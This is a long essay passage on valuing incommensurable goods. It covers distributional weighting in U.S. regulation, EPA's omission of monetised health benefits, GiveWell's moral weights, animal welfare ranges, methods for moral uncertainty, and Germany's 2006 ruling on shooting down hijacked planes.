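**(group's median income / national median income)^−1.4**

The exponent reflects how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. OMB chose 1.4, but estimates vary, and Acland and Greenberg, in *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting*, pooled many of them in an attempt to narrow the range. The choice matters a good deal:

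| Group's income | Weight, exponent 1 | Weight, exponent 1.4 | Weight, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the median | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Twice the median | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Suppose a rule would bring $60 to each person on half the median income and cost each person on twice the median $100, with equal numbers in both groups. The ordinary sum is a loss of $40 per pair. With an exponent of 1.4, the gain counts as $158 and the cost as $38, so the rule passes. It would still pass if each richer person lost $400.

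Economists who object to the weights point to this last result. If the government wants to help poorer people, it could tax the richer person $400 and hand over the money. Even if administrative costs and lost work used up half of it, the poorer person would get $200 instead of $60. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi called the weights the most problematic part of the new guidance because cost-benefit analysis would no longer be a test of efficiency. He was one of nine peer reviewers, and *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* reports that most of them thought the changes on distribution were ill-advised. The tax argument is strong when a transfer is likely to follow, but if Congress will not pass one, the poorer person's alternative to the $60 is to get nothing.

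Opponents also argued that the weights would hide a value judgement. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Distributional Weights Should Be Dropped from the Draft Circular A-4* warned that officials would think they were making a scientific decision when the judgement was "buried in the numbers". But any formula hides a value judgement, including the ordinary sum, which gives every dollar a weight of 1. Supporters regard equal weights as the biased choice, since a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, as the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues. An agency that published both weighted and unweighted totals would at least show readers when the result depended on the weights. If it used a single value of life for everyone, however, applying the weights to deaths would count the same correction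 twice, because a single value already favours the poor compared with their own willingness to pay.

The weights had little time to affect regulation. The revised guidance applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4*, 2023), and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. EPA's analyses now cite the 2003 edition.

### A rule without a health figure

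EPA changed its practice in a rule that limits nitrogen oxides (NOx) from new gas turbines, most of which generate electricity. NOx helps form ozone and fine particles. In November 2024, under President Biden, EPA proposed limits that would have required many turbines to use selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia to remove NOx from exhaust. The final rule of January 2026 requires this process only for large turbines that run much of the time. Some of the ammonia escapes and can itself form fine particles.

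| Compared with the 2006 rules | Proposal, 2024 | Final rule, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NOx in 2032 | 2,659 tons less | 15 to 296 tons less |
| Ammonia in 2032 | 232 tons more | 54 tons more |
| Effect on industry's costs | $166 million more | $34 to $87 million less |
| Value of health effects | $107 to $505 million | No figure |

The dollar amounts are totals over several years, discounted so that later sums count for less. The discount rates differ slightly. The proposal's health figures come from EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024), as quoted by environmental groups, and its cost comes from Utility Dive, a trade publication.

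EPA gave its reasons in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026). It said that its past estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", partly because it had often published single figures instead of ranges. It particularly criticised multiplying tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, since the harm from a ton depends on the weather, the local chemistry and how many people live downwind. It also argued that the effects of pollution become less certain as the air gets cleaner, and that it might be right to treat harm below the national air quality standards separately. Until it is confident enough in the modelling, EPA will report tons of emissions without a money value.

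The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported that, according to an internal email, the new wording would apply to every proposal from EPA's air office. Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* reported the reply of Lee Zeldin, EPA's administrator, that the agency would still consider lives saved. But the turbine analysis doesn't estimate how many deaths the rule would prevent or cause. It describes asthma, heart disease and early death in words, and gives numbers only for emissions in tons and costs in dollars.

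### How a blank becomes a zero

Suppose an agency can choose between no filter, a $10 million filter and a better $40 million filter. If it compares only costs, no filter ranks first and the better filter ranks last, even if the better filter would save a thousand lives. Leaving the lives out of the total has the same effect as valuing them at zero, even if nobody claims they are worth nothing.

EPA's summary table for the turbine rule has this form. Its last line gives "net costs", which are negative, and EPA writes that the rule is "estimated to be cost saving". All of the saving comes from a relaxed NOx limit for a type of large turbine that burns less fuel. EPA credits each of these turbines with 30 years of fuel savings, worth about $26 million after subtracting the turbine's higher price. EPA mentions the extra NOx as a "disbenefit" in a paragraph elsewhere but leaves it out of the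 table.

Agencies can check whether such an omission matters with a standard method, *break-even analysis*, which the 2003 edition of Circular A-4 recommends. They calculate how large the missing effect would have to be to change the result. EPA's range of emissions for 2032 implies that each of the efficient turbines emits about 117 tons more NOx a year than the turbine it replaces. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the extra NOx would cancel the $26 million saving if each ton did about $11,000 of harm. The benefits that EPA estimated for its 2024 proposal work out at roughly $12,000 to $57,000 per ton. The comparison is rough, and the table also omits the reduction in carbon dioxide from burning less fuel, but the harm from the extra NOx is large enough to turn the reported saving into a loss.

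EPA also had to weigh one unpriced effect against another. It cited the escaping ammonia as a reason not to require catalytic reduction, and for small and medium turbines it said that ammonia and other pollutants helped to "tip the scale". Environmental Defense Fund (2026) and three other groups petitioned EPA to reconsider, objecting that it had no scale on which to weigh these effects. Compared with the proposal, the final rule avoids 178 tons of ammonia in 2032 but leads to at least 2,363 more tons of NOx. Like doctors and minutes at the clinic, tons of the two gases can't be compared directly, so EPA needed to estimate the harm from each. It had done so for the proposal, and that estimate favoured cutting the NOx.

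### Do uncertain figures mislead?

EPA is right that a national average per ton is crude. Nobody knew where the new turbines would be, and a ton of NOx released near a city can do far more harm than one released in a desert, so a single figure that ignored location would mislead people. However, the 2024 analysis had given a range whose top was nearly five times its bottom. Subtracting the $166 million cost leaves between a net loss of $59 million and a net gain of $339 million. An official who saw those numbers could reasonably have decided either way, but would know that the case for the proposal depended on disputed estimates, which an official given no health figure cannot know.

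The agency treated uncertain costs differently. It did not know how many of the efficient turbines companies would build, so it assumed two to four every five years and published the resulting range of savings. The petitioners cite a study of past rules that found regulators had overestimated the costs of about half and underestimated the costs of only three. If uncertainty were a good reason to leave a number out, many of these costs would have to be left out too. Resources for the Future (2026), an environmental economics institute, concludes that leaving out one side biases the analysis towards weaker rules.

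EPA's doubts about the benefits of cleaner air might justify lower estimates. If fine particles did no harm below the national standard, cutting them in places that already met it would bring no health benefit. But EPA's 2024 review found evidence that the risk of death rises steadily with long-term exposure, with no safe threshold. Someone who distrusts that evidence could add a second estimate that counts only the harm above the standard. According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), business groups argue that regulators rely too much on reductions in fine particles to justify limits on other pollutants, such as mercury. The second estimate would answer that complaint too, because readers could see how much of the total came from particles and discount it if they wished.

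In February 2026 EPA repealed limits on mercury and other pollutants from coal plants. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reported that the agency again "did not quantify or monetize" the effects on health. More was at stake in September, when EPA repealed greenhouse gas limits for power plants. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (November 2026) estimates that the health benefits lost through that repeal are worth more than twice the savings EPA claimed. The estimate relies on the kind of modelling that EPA now distrusts, but the comparison would reverse only if the true benefits were less than half the estimate.

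Six environmental and health groups challenged the turbine rule in the federal appeals court in Washington on 16 March 2026, and the oil and gas industry has also challenged it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026). The petition for reconsideration cites an earlier fuel economy ruling, in which another appeals court held that the value of cutting carbon emissions was uncertain but "certainly not zero". On the other side, Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR, as Bracewell reports, that agencies must consider both costs and benefits but that no enforceable law specifies how. EPA has since revised the rule's text to correct technical and typographical errors, according to its notice of correction, *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026).

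### Objections to the price itself

Long before EPA stopped pricing these benefits, some philosophers and political scientists had argued against pricing them at all. One of them, Steven Kelman, pointed out in *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981) that people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Asking what residents would pay for clean air therefore assumes that they don't already have a right to it. He also thought that pricing a thing can lower its value, because calling something "not for sale" is one way people show how much they value it.

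Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), attacked the evidence from wages. A miner may take a dangerous job because he has a duty to feed his children, and treating his extra pay as the price he puts on his own life ignores that duty. She also distinguished what people do as consumers from what they would support as citizens. Someone can buy the cheaper car and, after hearing the arguments, vote for strict safety rules without being inconsistent. She thought decisions about safety belong in that kind of public argument.

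Neither of them has any reason to welcome EPA's new practice. Their objections are to converting deaths into dollars, but EPA stopped at tons of pollution, before estimating deaths. An agency can estimate deaths without pricing them, and a public debate about a pollution limit needs that estimate.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012, also defends putting a dollar value on life. In *Valuing Life* (2014) and earlier work, he argues that without numbers people judge risks badly, worrying about vivid dangers and neglecting dull ones. He also questions whether a higher value would help the people it is meant to protect. If everyone in a town would pay at most $100 to remove a small risk from the water, and the treatment adds $300 to each water bill, requiring the treatment forces people to buy something they think is not worth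 the money. This is a good argument when the same people bear the risk and pay the bill, but Sunstein admits that it is weaker when they do not. They often do not in the case of air pollution. People downwind of a turbine may get little of its electricity, and the amount they would pay to avoid the risk does not show whether the turbine's owner may expose them to it.

Defenders of a money value can add that any limit short of a total ban accepts some risk to save money. Suppose one rule costs $2 million for each death it prevents and another costs $200 million. Moving $200 million from the second rule to the first would prevent a hundred deaths instead of one. Anderson could answer that it also matters who imposed the risk and whether the victims agreed to it. Those considerations may justify some of the difference, but an official who relied on them would still have to explain why they justified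 spending a hundred times as much to prevent each death.

### What the sum has to assume

Amartya Sen accepts making values explicit and judging policies largely by their consequences. In *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000), he lists the further assumptions of the standard method and argues that many are optional. One is that the analysis must rank every pair of options. Sen thinks a partial ordering is often enough, because one can choose an option that no other option beats. The standard method also leaves out the intrinsic importance of rights, freedoms and people's motives, although these can be part of what a policy brings about.

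Sen's sharpest criticism is of willingness to pay. Someone who buys toothpaste gets it whatever other people do. The same person may gladly give $50 for clean air if everybody else does, but think it pointless to pay alone. An economist who treats clean air like toothpaste will misread the answer. Sen also rejects the usual defence of unweighted sums, that the winners from a policy could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. He argues that the defence is unnecessary if the winners do pay compensation, because nobody then loses, and that the mere possibility of compensation doesn't help the losers if they are never paid.

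The legal theorist Matthew Adler has developed the most complete alternative in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012) and later work. He replaces dollars with estimates of each person's well-being and ranks outcomes with a *social welfare function*, a formula that combines those estimates. A utilitarian function adds them, but Adler prefers a *prioritarian* function, which gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off.

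Suppose Ann's well-being is 4 and Bob's is 9, and an agency can raise either Ann's by 1 or Bob's by 1.2. On a utilitarian sum, the agency should help Bob, because his gain is larger. A simple prioritarian function adds up the square roots of their well-being instead. Ann's gain then counts as √5 − √4, or 0.236, and Bob's as √10.2 − √9, or 0.194, so the agency should help Ann.

This goes further than OMB's weights, which correct only for a dollar adding less to a richer person's well-being. *Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* (2023) argues that analysts should make only that correction and leave any concern for equality to decision-makers. Adler's method answers Sen's objections to willingness to pay and hypothetical compensation, but it requires comparing well-being between people and, for a function like this one, a non-arbitrary zero on the well-being scale. If the zero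 moves so that Ann is at 14 and Bob at 19, their gains count as 0.131 and 0.136, and the same formula favours Bob. The choice of zero therefore has to be justified, as UNDP's income floor did.

### Is any option free of serious wrong?

All of these methods answer the question of what to do. In *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000), Martha Nussbaum calls this the *obvious question* and distinguishes it from the *tragic question*, whether any available option is free of serious moral wrong. In Sophocles' *Antigone*, King Creon forbids the burial of a traitor who is Antigone's brother. Creon considers only the city and Antigone only her religious duty to her family, so neither sees that each choice violates something important. A cost-benefit analysis can show which choice is less bad, but on Nussbaum's view it treats the loss that choice causes as a cost like any other, even if no citizen should have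 to bear it.

She gives practical reasons for asking the second question. People who recognise a wrong they could not avoid may owe an apology or repair (philosophers call this remaining obligation a *moral remainder*). They may also look for ways to prevent the conflict from recurring. Nussbaum's example is poor parents in India who keep their children out of school because they need their labour. The state of Kerala responded with flexible school hours and free meals, which made it easier for families to have both the income and the schooling. An analysis that only compared lost wages with the value of schooling might have found the better of two bad options but missed Kerala's solution.

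Nussbaum calls a cost tragic only when people fall below a threshold of basic entitlements, such as health and education, and she leaves the threshold to be set by political argument. A well-off household with a slightly higher electricity bill does not fall below it, but a child whose asthma gets worse because a town needs power may, even if the turbine passes the best possible cost-benefit test. In that case the town could still build the turbine, but it would have a reason to pay for the child's treatment and to look for a site or technology that did not put the child at risk.

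## A charity comparing children's lives, incomes and chickens

A regulator in Washington can estimate the value of a statistical life from thousands of wage records. Charities that work in very poor countries have far less evidence and compare more kinds of outcome. GiveWell (2025), a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, gives the example of a donor who could use the same money to double the income of six very poor households for a year, correct clubfoot in five children, or prevent one child from dying of malaria.

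GiveWell compares programmes with different outcomes using *moral weights*, which set the value of each outcome relative to the others. One unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year.

| Outcome | Early 2019 | After a survey of recipients | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preventing a child's death | 48 | 100 | 84 for a newborn, 127 at ages 1 to 4, 134 at ages 5 to 9 |
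| Preventing an adult's death | 85 | 100 | 86 at age 40, 12 over age 80 |

A year of healthy life lost to disability counts for 2.3 units, and a lifetime of clubfoot for 30. If each household in the example has five members, the cash is worth 30 units, preventing a toddler's death is worth 127, and correcting the five cases of clubfoot is worth 150. Correcting clubfoot therefore ranks first, but preventing the toddler's death would rank first if a year lost to disability counted for less than about 1.95 units.

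GiveWell gets the 2.3 from its weights on deaths. It divides the weight at each age by the years a person of that age has left, and averages the results. It leaves out children under ten because its weights for the youngest are low relative to the years they would lose. A newborn with 60 years ahead gets only 1.4 units per year. That might be right if a baby has less of a stake in its future than an older child does, which is roughly what some of GiveWell's staff have thought. But it means the value of a lost year in the model depends on the age of the person who dies.

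In 2008 GiveWell preferred to leave such judgements to its donors. By 2017 it was collecting weights from its own staff, who knew the calculations well but had little insight into the lives of the people the programmes serve. The weights also shifted as staff came and went. So it paid for a survey of people like those its grants are meant to help.

### What people in Ghana and Kenya would trade

Between May and September 2019, the research organisation IDinsight interviewed 1,820 people from poor households in two counties of Kenya and two districts of Ghana. Their average consumption was $329 a year, and fewer than half could both read and write. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of finding out the interviewees' values.

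One was the standard question about willingness to pay. Interviewers described a new disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine or vaccine that would lower the risk by 5 or 10 in 1,000. They asked how much people would pay for it, in instalments if they liked. People said they would pay an average of $393, adjusted for local prices, for the smaller reduction, which implies a value of about $79,000 per statistical life. Extrapolating from American figures would have given about $14,000.

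The interviewers first trained people in probability, but 37 per cent still failed at least one check of understanding, and the main estimates exclude them. The rest were not very sensitive to the size of the risk reduction. One group heard about the smaller reduction first and offered $452 for it, while the other heard about the larger one first and offered $668. If each unit of risk had a fixed price, the second group should have offered twice as much as the first. Redfern and colleagues point out that educated people in rich countries have the same trouble with small probabilities.

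The other method asked people to choose between two programs for their community, and the researchers inferred an exchange rate from those choices, as in the kidney surveys. In IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash* (2019), Program A saves six young children and gives $1,000 to each of five extremely poor families, while Program B saves five children and gives $1,000 to each of some larger number of families. The number at which a person switches to B shows how many transfers they would accept in place of one child's life.

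The central estimate was 91 transfers, but 38 per cent of people never switched, even when Program B offered 10,000 transfers, or $10 million, against saving one child's life. In Ghana it was 52 per cent. These people have no finite exchange rate within the amounts tested, so there is no natural way to include them in an average. A median would still work in Kenya, where only 24 per cent never switched, but in Ghana the median respondent never switched. The fitted model gave 14.5 transfers for Kenya and 201 for Ghana, with margins of error much larger than the estimates.

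People refused the trade for different reasons. IDinsight reports that some thought lives and income could not morally be compared. In Chang's terms, they still compared the options, since they ranked the life first every time, but they rejected any common unit. Others doubted that the cash would be spent well. In IDinsight's *Inside participants’ responses* (2019), a woman given the name Patience says that families would waste the money on alcohol and food, and that even she would not have the discipline to spend it well. Her answer is about what cash does, so an analyst would be wrong to read it as the value she places on a life. By contrast, a man called Ali would have spent a whole $10,000 on cash transfers and nothing on mosquito nets, because "Poverty is a disease that is worse than malaria."

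When choosing between people of different ages, respondents strongly favoured the young. With the value of a child under five set at 1, the estimated value was 0.11 for someone aged 19 to 40 and −0.71 for someone over 40. Nobody interviewed said that older people's lives were bad. Many respondents had always picked the younger group whatever the numbers, and fitting a model that assumes a fixed value per life to those choices produced a negative value for the over-40s. Redfern and colleagues don't take that negative value literally.

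### What GiveWell did with the answers

IDinsight valued saving a child under five at $38,000 to $115,000, depending on the method, this time without adjusting for local prices. GiveWell's earlier weights had implied about $14,000. Its new weight of 100 comes to about $33,000 at the respondents' average consumption, still below IDinsight's range, and its current weight of 127 for a toddler comes to about $42,000. GiveWell also gave children and adults equal weight, though the respondents clearly had not.

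So the survey influenced the weights but did not determine them. In *New research on moral weights*, GiveWell warned against relying on it too heavily, which is reasonable given how far Kenya and Ghana differed. The source of the present age curve is harder to defend. In 2020 GiveWell asked roughly 70 of its largest donors to compare deaths at different ages and used their answers to adjust the two weights of 100. The recipients' survey had treated all children under five as one group, so it could not be used to compare a newborn with a toddler. But the donors knew little about the communities concerned, and GiveWell concedes that they were not a diverse group.

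GiveWell calls its own approach unsatisfactory and ad hoc. The weights it chooses affect which programmes it funds. Few of those programmes aim mainly to raise incomes, but more would qualify if GiveWell doubled the weight on consumption.

### How badly can a chicken fare?

GiveWell's weights cover only people. A donor who also cares about animals needs weights that compare animals with people. The most thorough attempt to provide them is Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*, which covers eleven farmed species. An animal's *welfare range* is the difference between the best and the worst it can fare at a given time, and the estimates express it as a fraction of the human range. They assume *hedonism*, the view that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and *unitarianism*, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.

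| Species | Median | Low end (5th percentile) | High end (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 | 0.869 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 | 1.149 |

The median for chickens describes intensity at a moment, and people live much longer than chickens, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. An animal with a range of 0.5 and a lifespan of 10 years has a sixteenth of the lifetime capacity of a human who lives for 80 years.

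Nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's pain directly, so the researchers looked for *proxies*, traits that might go with more intense experience. They started with theories of what pleasure and pain do for an animal, such as helping it learn or letting it compare different options on a single scale. From these they derived more than 90 traits, including parental care and the ability to stop doing something once it no longer brings a reward. They then searched the scientific literature for evidence that each species has each trait.

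Rethink Priorities built several models to turn such a list into a number. It dropped those that lacked data or needed extra assumptions, and one that gave all species equal ranges, because critics could say this favoured animals. It combined the rest by simulation, drawing repeatedly from their possible values. It also adjusted for the chance that some animals experience more moments per second than humans do, which is one reason the top of the range for pigs and shrimp is above 1. Finally, it allowed for the chance that an animal feels nothing. The technical document, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, puts the average probability of sentience at 0.93 for pigs and 0.88 for chickens.

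Rethink Priorities illustrates the use of these numbers with hens. Suppose that a hen in a conventional cage is half as badly off as a hen can be, and a hen in a cage-free barn a quarter. If ranges are symmetrical around zero, each year outside the cage is worth a quarter of the chicken's range, measured in healthy years of human life. Multiplying by GiveWell's 2.3 puts hens, incomes and children on one scale:

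| Chicken estimate | Healthy human years per hen per year | Hens moved for a year that equal one toddler's life |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.0005 | 110,000 |
| Median | 0.083 | 665 |
| 95th percentile | 0.217 | 254 |

At the median estimate, moving six hens to better living conditions for a year counts for slightly more than doubling a poor person's consumption for a year, and moving five counts for slightly less. Neither organisation has endorsed this calculation, and the figures for the hens' living conditions are only illustrative. If hens can suffer nine times as intensely as they can enjoy themselves, with the same total range, each hen's gain nearly doubles. But a donor who gives to both causes is already acting on some exchange rate between them, and the table shows the rate that a popular set of estimates implies.

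### How much the assumptions matter

James Brobin published a critique in June 2026. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, concentrates on the model that contributes most to the results, which adds up 48 behavioural proxies. An animal scores for being social whether it lives like a shrimp or like a bonobo. Species that nobody has studied score low for that reason alone. And the list could have been longer. With 5,000 narrow traits in place of 48, he suspects, cleverer animals would pull further ahead. (He says that the equal-range model was one of those combined, but Rethink Priorities' own account says that it was left out.)

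Bob Fischer, who led the project, agreed with all of these limitations in a reply under the post. He added that addressing them would raise some figures and lower others: more research would raise those for fish and flies, while grading the traits would lower some others. He called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own. He thinks the support for the results comes from a more general argument that if welfare is a matter of pleasure and pain, large differences between species need evidence, and there is little of it.

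That argument depends heavily on its starting point. One could just as well start from the brain and assume that an animal's range is proportional to its number of neurons raised to some power. Shrimp have about a millionth as many neurons as humans. With a power of 0, shrimp and humans have equal ranges; with a power of 1, the shrimp's range is a millionth of the human's; and with a power of 2, it is a millionth of a millionth. A comment on *Discussions of p sentience of small animals miss the point* treats all of these powers as reasonable. Depending on which is right, a programme for the humane slaughter of shrimp is between about 1.7 millionths and 1.7 million times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities.

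Rethink Priorities doesn't rely on neuron counts because many neurons may have nothing to do with feeling, and being able to do arithmetic need not make pain worse. These are good reasons to doubt a power of 1, but they don't show which other power would be right. Rethink Priorities also admits that it has no independent check on its estimates. It thought its own result, that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon, was implausible, but kept it because it saw no principled way to correct it.

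The project's later book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, calls its results tentative and a proof of concept. It puts shrimp at about 8 per cent of the human range, compared with the earlier median of 3 per cent. Fischer wrote in 2026 that he had never taken the precise numbers very seriously, and that critics should have equally low confidence in the alternatives.

The table gives medians, but expected value depends on the mean. The shrimp estimates include a one in twenty chance of a range above 1.149. That chance alone adds at least 0.057, nearly twice the median, to the mean. This unlikely part of the distribution therefore contributes most of the expected value for shrimp.

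### Two theories and no common unit

More research on chickens would not settle whether a chicken's welfare matters as much as an equal amount of human welfare. Rethink Priorities assumes that it does and finds the opposite view very hard to defend. Suppose a donor is less sure, with 80 per cent confidence in a human-first view, under which she should buy mosquito nets, and 20 per cent in an equal-weight view, under which she should pay to get hens out of cages.

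The most discussed proposal is to *maximise expected moral value* (or "expected choiceworthiness"). The donor would use Jill's calculation about the three drugs, but replace the medical possibilities with moral theories and treat credence in each theory as its probability.

Say that on the human-first view nets are better than hens by one of that view's units, and that on the equal view hens are better than nets by one of its own. Let one equal-view unit count for k human-first units. The expected advantage of nets is then

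**0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × k**

Nets win by 0.6 if k is 1, the options tie if k is 4, and hens win by 1.2 if k is 10, even though the donor still thinks the theory favouring nets is four times as likely to be right. In general, a theory with credence q prevails once k exceeds (1 − q)/q. At a credence of 1 per cent the threshold is 99, which a theory that counts each of several billion shrimp could easily exceed. Some philosophers respond by ignoring very small probabilities or by capping how much can be at stake. But ignored small risks can add up, and a cap implies that saving a person matters less if many others are already safe.

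The donor's credences don't determine k. Suppose she multiplies every number in the equal view by ten. The view still ranks all acts as before, including risky ones, and she has no more or less reason to believe it. But k is now ten times as large, which may reverse her choice. The clinic's council could correct its weights for a change from minutes to seconds, but nobody knows how to convert between the units of different views.

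Sometimes the theories agree on enough to give the donor a common scale. If both views agree on what saving a child is worth, the donor can set that value at 1 on both. Helping the hens is then worth 0 on the human-first view and some amount h on the equal view. If the donor gives the equal view a probability of 0.2, helping the hens has the higher expected value when 0.2 × h is more than 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the common ground approach and notes that it is unlikely to help with theories as different as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics.

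Even where it applies, the answer can depend on which common ground one picks. Suppose a donor gives equal credence to two views. The hen programme is worth a tenth as much as the net programme on one view and ten times as much on the other. If she sets the value of nets at 1 on both views, the hen programme has the higher expected value, at (0.1 + 10)/2, or 5.05. If she sets the value of hens at 1 on both, the net programme has the higher expected value, also 5.05. To choose between these scales, she needs a reason to think that one of the programmes really has the same value on both views.

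### Ways of doing without the ratio

**Following the most likely theory** does not require comparing units. The donor buys nets, because the human-first view has most of her credence. But this approach ignores the stakes, so it would let a person with 49 per cent credence that some animals have moral standing inflict massive harm on them for a trivial human benefit. The result also depends on how one counts theories. If the donor notices that her human-first view consists of five slightly different views with 16 per cent each, the equal view becomes the most likely at 20 per cent, and she must switch to hens. Johan Gustafsson, one of the approach's main defenders, gave it up in 2022 because it can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation on every theory the person finds at all credible.

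**Equalising the stakes** gives each theory an influence that depends only on its credence. Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that in every choice the gap between the best and the worst option should count the same on each theory. Consider two choices that the donor faces one after the other:

| Choice | Option | Human-first view | Equal view |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0 | 5 |
| First | B | 1 | 0 |
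| Second | C | 2 | 0 |
| Second | D | 0 | 1 |
| Second | E | −18 | 0 |

In the first choice, B gets 0.8 and A gets 0.2, so she picks B. In the second, option E stretches the human-first scale to 20 units, although nobody would choose it. C therefore gets only 0.8 × 2/20, or 0.08, and D wins with 0.2. Together B and D score 1 on each view, whereas A and C would have scored 2 and 5. The rule therefore violates even a weak *unanimity* condition, that one should not end up with a plan if every theory ranks another available plan higher. This happens because the exchange rate between the theories changes from one choice to the next, as it did when the farmer's field stretched the council's scale for journeys.

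Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord avoid this by fixing the rate once, over all possible acts. They rescale each theory so that its scores have the same *variance*, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. The weakness is that somebody has to choose which possible acts go into the calculation and how much each counts. If it includes only nets and hens, the two views have equal variance, k is 1, and nets win. Adding an act that the donor could never perform, with a score of 10 on the human-first view and 0 on the equal view, spreads out the human-first scores. The rescaling then shrinks them, k rises to about 9.5, and hens win. There are infinitely many possible acts, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that there is any principled way to weight them.

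**Rank voting** suits the many theories, such as Kant's, that rank acts without measuring how much better or worse one is than another. In one version, the Borda count, each theory gives an option one point for every option it beats, multiplied by the donor's credence in that theory. With two options, the likelier theory's preferred option always wins, whatever is at stake. With more options, adding near-duplicates can change the result. Suppose the donor is choosing between nets and five almost identical hen programmes, and both views rank the hen programmes in the same order. On the human-first view nets beat all five, scoring 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. The best hen programme gets 0.8 × 4 from that view and 0.2 × 5 from the equal view, and wins with 4.2 points. With only three hen programmes, nets would have won by 2.4 to 2.2. The Borda count therefore violates Arrow's independence condition,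 and whoever draws up the list of options can influence the result.

**A moral parliament** replaces the formula with bargaining. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it, here 80 and 20. The delegates negotiate and then vote. Under simple majority rule the 80 could win every vote without negotiating, so Bostrom had the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes.

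Suppose the donor has ten grants to make and the human-first delegates care equally about all of them. Without a deal, they expect to get their way on eight. If they give up the hen grant in return for support on the other nine, they get their way on nine. The equal-view delegates also gain if the hen grant matters to them more than 2.25 times as much as each of the others. Such a deal can let a small minority win where it cares most, and no one needs to know k because each side compares stakes only within its own theory.

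The drawback is that the answer depends on the rules of an imaginary parliament. If the donor has only one grant to make, the minority has nothing to trade and the grant goes to nets. The outcome may also change with what happens if talks fail, who sets the agenda, and whether delegates may trade votes on an act their theory forbids outright. Moral theories do not specify which parliamentary rules are right, so the designer has to choose them on other grounds.

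### Should the donor's doubts matter at all?

Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden think this search is a mistake. On their view, what a person ought to do depends on which moral principles are true and on her evidence about ordinary facts, but not on how confident she is in each moral theory. If hens matter as much as the equal view implies, the donor should help them even if she is nearly certain that they don't. Harman argues that the alternative would excuse people for being ignorant of basic morality. Weatherson objects that a good person cares about hens and children, and that caring about "doing whatever is right" as such is a kind of fetish. He also sees a regress, because a donor who is unsure which moral theory is true will also be unsure which method to use for handling that uncertainty, and then which method to use for choosing among those methods.

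The regress may be less damaging than it looks, because a donor can take account of some of her doubts without taking account of all of them, and under some conditions the higher-level methods converge on the same option. The other two objections concern how to judge the donor, and they don't help her decide what to fund. Telling her to follow the true theory is like telling Jill to prescribe the drug that cures, because even if there is a true theory, the donor has to make the grant before she knows which one it is.

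## A German court that refused to weigh lives against lives

The donor's methods all allow her to trade children against hens if the numbers are right. Some moral and legal rules forbid a trade whatever the numbers are. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied such a rule in February 2006, when it held that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent people on board, even to save many more people on the ground.

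The case concerned the Aviation Security Act of January 2005. Germany adopted it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a scare in January 2003, when an armed man hijacked a small plane, circled Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed once his demands were met. The Act allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane if the hijackers evidently meant to kill people with it and nothing else could stop them. The air force first had to try warnings, diversion and warning shots. Six people challenged the shoot-down power because they often flew and might be on such a plane.

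### Why the passengers' lives could not go into the sum

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) relies on the guarantees of life and human dignity in Germany's constitution, the Basic Law. Parliament may limit the right to life by statute, but dignity is inviolable, and the court has long held that it forbids the state to treat a person as a mere object. Passengers on a hijacked plane can neither escape nor influence what happens to them. The court reasoned that if the state kills them to save others, it disposes of their lives as the hijackers do, although the passengers are also victims it has a duty to protect.

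Supporters of the law answered that the passengers would be dead within minutes anyway. The court replied that the protection of life and dignity does not depend on how long a person has left to live. It also doubted that anyone could be sure the passengers would die. The pilots' association had told the court that interceptors can't get close enough to see much of what is happening on board, so the hijackers' aims usually remain a guess until the end. Passengers might also do something that makes shooting unnecessary.

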